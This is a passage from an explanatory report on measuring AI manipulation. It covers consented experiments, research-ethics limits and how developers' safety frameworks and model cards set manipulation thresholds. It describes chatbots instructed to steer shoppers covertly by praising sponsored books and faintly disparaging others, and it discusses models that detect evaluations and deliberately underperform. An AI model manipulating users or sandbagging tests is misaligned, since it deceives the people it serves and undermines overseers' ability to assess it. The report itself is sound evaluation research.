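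| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money on their strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the AI also affected people who already preferred the fund it was promoting. Of those who talked to the manipulative AI, 49 per cent moved at least half of their remaining money into that fund, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 4.76, although the share was just under three times as high.

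The AI increased petition signing in the policy studies from 34 per cent to about 40 per cent, but its effect on donations could be due to chance. In health, only the AI with manipulative instructions persuaded significantly more people to switch than the cards did, and neither version of the AI significantly changed what people did with their money.

The cover stories cannot explain the contrast between finance and health, because both involved testing a platform. Participants in the health studies found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because its safeguards on medical topics made the conversation stilted. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. The finance results may be large partly because the funds were fictitious. Participants had no experience with them and could not check what the AI told them, so some of the change may have come from learning about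 an unfamiliar task.

The finance bonus is also hard to interpret as a sign of obedience to the AI. Participants could invest it in whichever strategy they had chosen, so someone who had rejected the AI's advice but felt confident could also invest it.

Telling the AI to be manipulative affected its responses more than people's behaviour. In the policy studies, the share of responses containing at least one manipulative tactic rose from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but people were about equally likely to change sides either way. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change but may not have caused it. The AI may have used those tactics more on people who were already resisting.

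No group in the nine studies learned the AI's goal before the conversation, so the results cannot show how much concealing it mattered. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online study is far removed from ordinary life and that theirs could not cause real harm. They tested only text conversations between one person and one AI, and did not study companionship, romance or mental health.

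### A chatbot that sold books

The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* included a group that knew about the promotion. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of about 5,500. A randomly chosen fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored".

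Some participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third was also meant to persuade people, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product. A fourth was instructed to persuade people without their noticing.

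| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

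Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, since choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to persuade had a very large effect, with no significant differences between the five models. Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported noticing any bias.

The chatbot's method helps explain why so few participants noticed. It praised the sponsored books and either attached warnings and reservations to the others or described them in a flat sentence. It rarely contradicted the catalogue. A lukewarm description of an unfamiliar novel does not look like a sales tactic, so participants' knowledge of persuasion tactics did little to help them notice it.

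Hiding the aim cut the chatbot's advantage over the search engine from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3, mainly because the chatbot treated the books more evenly. A company that wanted to avoid detection would therefore have to give up some influence, at least with these models and instructions.

### What the warning changed

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 15.2 to an increase of 3.8. The best estimate is therefore that they removed 15 per cent of the chatbot's 38.8-point advantage over the search engine. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 40 per cent of that advantage to a small gain. This includes a loss of a quarter, the lower end of the range for warnings about political chatbots, but not a loss of a half.

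The comparison has a weakness, because participants were not randomly assigned to the warned and unwarned groups. The researchers recruited the warned group in a separate study about two weeks later. They used the same website and procedure, so the groups were probably similar.

Shoppers may also have had less reason to resist than people discussing politics, since they wanted suggestions for a book. The label showed which book the company was promoting, but not that the chatbot was playing down the alternatives.

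Even in the warned group, the average score for identifying promoted books was only 35.1 per cent. Some people may have noticed the labels but not reported them, because the question was about "bias", a word they might not use for promotion the shop had openly announced.

Participants had little at stake. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take 1 dollar instead, and between 61 and 70 per cent in each group took the dollar, although books in the catalogue cost 7.40 dollars on average. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between groups, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books it promoted. But people who preferred a dollar to the book they chose may not have cared much which book it was, and were probably easy to steer.

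After the debriefing, the researchers again let participants choose between the book and a dollar. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell just as much among people who had known about the sponsorship from the start. The debriefing described the study as research on manipulation by AI, so some people may have taken the dollar to show that they would not be manipulated. Participants could not pick a different book, so the second choice cannot show how many would have avoided the sponsored one if they had known about the sponsorship.

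### Other things researchers can withhold

Researchers can also conceal whether the participant is talking to an AI or a person, as in a study that compared an AI with expert human debaters. Participants may then mistake the AI for a person, but if their partner argues for one policy throughout, they can still tell that the purpose is to persuade them.

Researchers can also ask participants to consent to being misled without saying how. Brown University advises researchers to tell participants that some parts of the study will not be explained until it ends. This respects participants' choice more than an unannounced cover story does, but it gives them a reason to look for a trick. They might suspect the AI, the payment or the stated topic, even if the deception involves none of these.

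Phishing messages trick people into clicking harmful links or revealing passwords. In some phishing studies, participants agree to receive a harmless imitation at some point in the coming weeks, and it arrives among their ordinary email. They know in principle that they are in a study, but not that this message is part of it.

| Design | Knows about the study | Knows an AI is involved | Knows someone wants to persuade them |
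|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story about testing a platform | Yes | Yes | Only if they work it out |
| Undisclosed partner | Yes | Only if they guess | Usually, from the arguments |
| Consent to unspecified deception | Yes, and that some of what they hear may be false | Depends on the study | Depends, but they have a reason to suspect |
| Contact at an unknown later time | Yes, but may not connect it with the message | Only if they guess | Only if they recognise the attempt |

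Contacting participants after a delay comes closest to testing unaware people, and participants read the message with their usual attention. Researchers could also use the delay to measure how long awareness lasts. Suppose they randomly assign 3,000 volunteers to receive the message after one day, two weeks or three months. If 8 per cent click after a day, 14 per cent after two weeks and 15 per cent after three months, most of the initial wariness has probably worn off within two weeks. The 15 per cent would then be a reasonable estimate of the click rate among similar people who had never heard of the study, unless joining it had made participants permanently more careful.

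Conversations with a persuasive AI would be harder to study this way. A phishing test is over when someone clicks, but a chatbot would have to contact people unexpectedly and talk to them for several minutes. Many would ignore it, as people ignored the adverts for a political chatbot, so researchers would need a large sample. They would also need to measure opinions in a survey with no visible connection to the chatbot.

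### Does agreeing to be deceived change the results?

The bookshop experiments admitted only people who had told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Ballot and colleagues used the same filter in their vaccine experiment, where about a third of the human-label group realised the label was false. Far fewer people were suspicious of the bookshop chatbot, so accepting deception in general does not seem to make everyone suspicious of a particular AI. Neither study can show how much difference the filter made, because every participant had passed it.

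Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people a consent form with or without a sentence saying that some information in the study may be false. They would need to count everyone who opened a form, since the added sentence might lead the most distrustful people to decline to take part, leaving a more trusting sample.

Telling the AI that participants have consented can also affect its behavior. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the instructions for the two covertly persuasive chatbots stated that users had "fully consented to being deceived". A model with safeguards against deceiving customers might mislead people more readily after reading this than it would in a real shop. The study would then overstate what a company could get the model to do with ordinary instructions, though a dishonest company could include the same sentence. The chatbot in the warned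 group used much the same tactics without this sentence, which suggests that the sentence made little difference here.

Concealment can also raise the measured effect by preventing people from checking what they are told. Akbulut and colleagues kept participants in the browser window, and the bookshop researchers asked theirs not to look up the books online. At home, a suspicious person can search for a charity or read reviews. A cover story may therefore leave people less suspicious than an open study would, but also less able to protect themselves than in ordinary life.

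### What research ethics allows

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, according to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A study that a company funds itself may therefore fall outside the rule. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics reviewed Google DeepMind's studies.

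The rule normally requires researchers to explain a study's purpose before people agree to take part. An ethics board can let them leave this out only if the research would be impracticable otherwise and involves no more than *minimal risk*, which means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine tests. Participants should also get the missing information afterwards where appropriate. Boards can approve riskier research if the expected benefits justify it, but participants then need to know what they are agreeing to, so researchers generally can't hide an AI's purpose in those studies.

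Some brief and harmless studies of adults are exempt from most of these requirements. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that the exemption is for research where a board's review would add little protection. The exemption allows deception only if people agree in advance that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" the study's nature or purposes (wording reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*). One example of a suitable task is dividing a small amount of money with another person.

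Psychologists have a separate professional standard, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), which allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would work. Psychologists may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The association was still revising the code in August 2026, when its convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, included a session on the current draft.

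Universities also set their own rules. The University of Arizona's *Deception Research* (2022) prohibits deceiving people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. This is a problem for studies of manipulation, because some people who would agree to test an investment platform would refuse if they knew an AI would try to manipulate them. Researchers could describe the true design to a separate group beforehand and ask whether they would take part. If a quarter of them said no, the cover story would be hard to defend.

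Debriefing can also make it harder to measure how long persuasion lasts. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* calls for debriefing as soon as feasible, unless the ethics board approves a delay for scientific reasons. If researchers tell participants that an AI was trying to change their minds and then survey them a month later, a small remaining effect could mean that the persuasion faded by itself or that the debriefing removed it.

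### High stakes, long relationships and vulnerable people

These rules protect participants, but they also exclude the situations in which manipulation could do the most harm. British and American participants in the finance studies expected to risk at most half of a one-pound or one-dollar bonus. Researchers could not secretly have an AI talk people into moving their life savings. As with the small donations to Save the Children, such low stakes may exaggerate the AI's influence. They could also understate it, because an AI could exploit the fear of losing a large sum, which a one-dollar bonus does not create.

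Long relationships with an AI are also difficult to study. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for six months may trust its advice far more than that of a chatbot they started using ten minutes ago. An experiment that built such a relationship with a hidden aim would have to conceal that aim for months, and the debriefing could itself cause serious distress, because participants would learn that the companion had been used against them.

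The Common Rule also requires extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children and people with impaired decision-making. Researchers often exclude them altogether. Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's users is in a mental health crisis, and the chatbot can talk one in ten of those people into something seriously harmful but has no such effect on anyone else. With a million users, it could harm 1,000 people. A study of 1,000 volunteers that screens out people in crisis would find no cases. Doubling or tripling that result to allow for participants' wariness would still give zero, so in this example the choice of participants matters far more than what they know.

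Ethics also limits how aggressively researchers can prompt the AI when the participants are real people. Akbulut and colleagues could use more aggressive prompts when a second language model played the participant. In those simulated conversations, 64.5 per cent of the responses from the AI with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative tactic, about twice the rate with humans. The researchers think the rate was higher probably because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

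Researchers can openly study some of the situations missing from existing research. They could recruit people who already use an AI companion, explain that it will sometimes try to change their minds about harmless matters, and compare its influence with that of an unfamiliar chatbot. This would show whether a long relationship makes persuasion easier, but only among people who know the AI may try to persuade them.

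## Inferring that a model cannot manipulate from consented studies

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely on consented studies despite their gaps. To argue from one of them that the model lacks a dangerous level of manipulative capability, the developer first needs a danger threshold, T, the smallest effect on unaware targets that would make the model dangerous. It then takes the upper end of the confidence interval around the measured effect, U, because the study may have underestimated the effect by chance. If participants moved 4 points further than a control group, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 6, U is 6. The developer must also claim that people outside the study would not move further than the participants did. Given that claim, the model passes if T is 10 points, because U is below T.

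Finding no statistically significant effect is not enough to infer that a model cannot manipulate. With 50 people per group and the variation in ratings typical of these studies, the margin of error is about 10 points. An estimate of 3 points would not be significant, but U would be nearly 13.

A larger study reduces this problem but does not strengthen the claim about people outside the study, because the confidence interval accounts only for chance.

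### The break-even point

Leave demand effects aside for a moment, and let s be the share of the effect that awareness removes. A measured effect of U then corresponds to an effect of U / (1 − s) on unaware people. The developer's conclusion holds as long as

U / (1 − s) < T, or equivalently s < 1 − U/T

If the upper bound on the measured effect is U = 6 points and the threshold is T = 10, the break-even point is 1 − 0.6, or 40 per cent. If awareness removes 30 per cent of the effect, unaware people could move by up to 8.6 points, so the study understates the effect but the model is still below the threshold. If awareness removes half, they could move by up to 12 points, and the study no longer shows that the model is below the threshold.

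The experiments on labels and warnings give some idea of which shares are plausible.

| If awareness removed as much as | Share removed | Largest effect on unaware people when U is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI label, best estimate | About 0% | 6 |
| An AI label, upper limit | 16% | 7.1 |
| Knowing that a partner is an AI, when one would otherwise think it human | 19 to 45% | 7.4 to 10.9 |
| A general warning about AI persuasion | 25 to 50% | 8 to 12 |
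| Full purpose disclosure | About 50% | 12 |

The two label figures come from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where nearly everyone had recognised the AI anyway. The third row uses Ballot and colleagues' vaccine conversations, with and without an adjustment for the sceptics they removed. This row matters most to a developer worried about bots that pose as people. The figure for purpose disclosure is also uncertain, because its confidence interval of 34 to 71 per cent includes the break-even point.

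None of these percentages measures s directly, because everyone in those experiments already knew about the study. A developer can reasonably hope to be near the top of the table if its consent form mentions only a chat with an AI, but should expect to be nearer the bottom if the form explains that the AI will try to change people's minds. In that second case, with U at 6, the study would no longer support the claim that the model cannot manipulate.

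Demand effects change the sum. If differential demand adds d points to the measured effect, only U − d of those points are real, and the condition becomes

s < 1 − (U − d)/T

If participants exaggerated their change by 2 points to be helpful, the break-even point rises from 40 to 60 per cent. If they played down their change by 2 points to avoid looking gullible, it falls to 20 per cent. Assuming exaggeration favours the developer, so a developer should claim that allowance only if it has measured it. Understatement is hard to dismiss, because the earlier calculation from de Quidt and colleagues' weak cues put the upper limit on an effect 3.2 points above the measured figure. Adding 3.2 points to a U of 6 lowers the break-even point to 8 per cent.

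Allowing for awareness also requires a larger study. Suppose the measured effect is 3 points and T is 10. With no allowance, the developer needs a margin of error below 7 points, which takes about 100 people in each group. If the developer allows for awareness halving the effect, U must be below 5, so the margin must be below 2 points and each group needs about 1,200 people. Adjusting for participants' first ratings would reduce both sample sizes.

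### Why a large effect settles more than a small one

Suppose that awareness can only make people harder to persuade. Then a consented study that finds an effect of 14 points, with an interval from 12 to 16, shows that unaware people would move by at least 12 points. If the threshold T is 10 points, the claim that the model cannot manipulate is false, however much awareness reduced the effect. A small effect doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since it could come from a weak model or from wary participants.

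The smaller the effect in a consented study, the stronger the evidence that the model cannot manipulate. With T at 10 and U at 1, the break-even point is 90 per cent, far beyond the effect of any warning that researchers have tested on arguments for a policy. To dismiss the result, a critic would have to believe that the model relies on techniques that fail almost completely once people are on guard. With U at 8, the break-even point is 20 per cent, which ordinary wariness could be enough to reach.

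If demand inflates results, a large effect is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe. If 3 of the 14 points are due to politeness, the interval for the real effect runs from 9 to 13 and no longer rules out a safe model. A large effect is also weaker evidence if people trust a chatbot more because a university is behind it, since s is then negative and the measured effect is no longer a lower bound. Demand is easier to deal with than this added trust, because much of it can be removed by comparing the AI with human persuaders arguing for the same policy, as in the comparison where the AI beat expert debaters.

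Ratings measure the combined effect of honest and manipulative persuasion. If everything the model does moves people by less than 10 points, its manipulative tactics alone are unlikely to move them by more. But a shift of 14 points might come entirely from sound arguments, so it would show that the model is persuasive without showing that it can manipulate.

A large effect also refutes only a claim about the outcome the researchers measured. Akbulut and colleagues found that the AI moved many people between fictitious investment funds, but this doesn't show that it could persuade them to give up their savings. A developer can accept such a result and still argue that the model falls short of the danger threshold, as Google DeepMind does.

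### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for handling severe risks from its models (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. The change must also be enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

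The framework contains an explicit inability argument. A model that reaches no critical level poses an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. But the definition does not include a number, so somebody has to decide how large a shift in a survey would correspond to severe harm. The framework provides no method for doing so.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level and calls the gap between them a "safety buffer". According to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. The buffer is meant to allow for progress between tests. It was not designed to allow for participants who are harder to persuade than real targets, and the same margin can't cover both at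 once. Suppose the critical level is 10 points, the alert threshold is 7, and a model scores 6. If participants' awareness hid half the effect, the true score is 12, which is already above the critical level.

The company may also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious. But in established risk management, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risk (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Outsiders cannot check whether a developer did this unless it publishes the threshold.

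### What the Gemini reports contain

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 consenting people in the UK. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards. The chatbots changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that the model had not reached the critical level.

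The comparison with the older model offers limited reassurance, because it could have missed a sizeable increase. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, and half of those assigned to the older one changed their minds, a rise to 59 per cent with the newer one would have gone undetected about half the time.

The report mentions a safety margin, which allows for uncertainties including "the limits of our threat modeling and evaluations". Participant awareness could be one of those limits. But the company does not give the margin's size, and the section on manipulation does not discuss whether people who had agreed to take part might be harder to persuade.

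The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most specific result. The largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The card includes neither a confidence interval for the 3.6 nor a figure for the threshold, so readers lack both U and T, which they need to calculate the break-even point.

A later result suggests how much the choice of test matters. Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, in finance and found an odds ratio of 4.76, about a third higher than the maximum in the release test, which used petitions and donations. They concluded that results in one domain do not predict results in another. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 4.76 would have crossed the alert threshold.

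Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports no new manipulation test. The company judged that the model had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas and relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any error that participants' awareness caused in those results therefore carries over to the new model. This approach also assumes that if the model had become more persuasive, it would have improved at general tasks too.

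Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, comes closest to acknowledging the problem. The model could influence people in one-to-one conversations but remained below the alert threshold, and the company acknowledged that "testing environments may under-elicit capabilities". Participants' wariness could be one cause. The company does not mention wariness or adjust the result, but it cites possible under-elicitation as a reason to keep developing safeguards.

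Models can also be aware of a test. The same card describes Gemini 3.7 Flash as able to tell when it is being tested, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that recognised a persuasion study and held back would lower the measured effect further. If participants' wariness removed 25 per cent of the effect and the model's restraint removed 25 per cent of the rest, the total loss would be 44 per cent. If the break-even point is 40 per cent, the two losses together would break the argument, though neither would alone.

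### Tests without people, and the EU's code

Other organisations also assess manipulation. Shanghai AI Laboratory included it among seven risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). But not every developer tests it on people.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses what the word is. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI reasons that a model that does badly at such a simple manipulation task does not pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion.

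Participant awareness can't distort this result because the test had no human participants, but the inference is weaker for other reasons. A model could be poor at word games but very good at arguing for a policy or an investment, so the game is a doubtful proxy. The defender was a small language model, which may be harder or easier to influence than a person. xAI tested the model acting alone, although customers can also use it as a team of agents.

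In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It requires rigorous evaluations whose results hold outside the test environment, and a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, including the chance that an evaluation failed to reveal everything a model can do. A developer could hardly meet these requirements in a persuasion study without considering what participants knew, but the Code does not specifically mention participants' knowledge and leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

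Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its results, and that the Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can ethically cause only small, harmless changes, so they must also infer significant harm from those changes. Small effects on individuals could add up to a large effect on a society.

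| Document | Test of manipulation | Discusses participants' awareness | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro report | 610 consenting people | No | Yes, size not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Odds ratio against a non-AI baseline | No | Buffer for progress between tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash card | None of its own | No | None beyond the earlier model's |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash card | Studies with people | Only as possible under-elicitation | Alert threshold, figure not given |
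| Grok 4.20 card | Word game between models | Does not apply | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Left to the developer | Not specifically | Required, size not set |

### A fixed correction factor

Regulators or developers could agree to multiply every consented result by the same number before comparing it with the threshold. They could choose 2, on the assumption that awareness halves the effect, as full purpose disclosure did. A U of 6 would then become 12, and the model would fail.

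The main argument for a fixed correction factor is that developers would otherwise usually make no adjustment. That amounts to a factor of 1, which assumes that awareness doesn't reduce the measured effect at all and is probably not the best guess. A fixed factor would make the assumption explicit and stop developers from choosing a convenient correction after seeing their results. Anyone could also apply it to a published study. Engineers multiply the expected load on a bridge for much the same reason, even though they don't know exactly how wrong their estimate is.

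A single correction factor would favour studies that suppress more of the effect, because the bias depends on what participants knew. Two developers might test the same model, which would move unaware people by 12 points. One uses a cover story, loses only 10 per cent of the effect to awareness, and measures 10.8. The other tells participants exactly what the AI will try to do, loses half the effect, and measures 6. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 16.2 and 9. If T is 10, the second developer would pass a dangerous model because its study gave participants more warning.

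A single correction factor would also not suit every kind of influence. Wood and Quinn's review found that warnings had a much larger effect when an issue affected people personally, and the banners about a flattering chatbot hardly changed its influence. A factor taken from studies of political arguments could be too small for financial advice and too large for flattery.

A rule that specified a factor of 2 would also have to specify the scale, because the result depends on how a developer reports the effect. For example, if 30 per cent of people who read the flashcards change their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 61 per cent of those who talk to the AI do so, a gap of 31 percentage points. Doubling that gap gives an odds ratio of about 25, whereas doubling the effect on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds ratios gives about 13.

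A correction factor that varied with the study's design would avoid the worst of these problems. Regulators could require a larger factor for studies that disclose the AI's purpose than for those that use a convincing cover story, so that telling participants more would no longer help a model pass. Better still, a developer could randomly assign participants to different consent forms and use the results to estimate part of the correction for its own model and topic.

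The break-even calculation then shows how much study awareness itself could reduce the effect before the argument fails. If U is 6, T is 10 and the developer finds that the wording of its form removes 20 per cent of the effect, the argument holds only if study awareness removes less than 25 per cent of what remains. The developer would have to defend that figure with evidence from elsewhere, and no experiment has yet measured how much study awareness reduces the effect of a persuasive AI.
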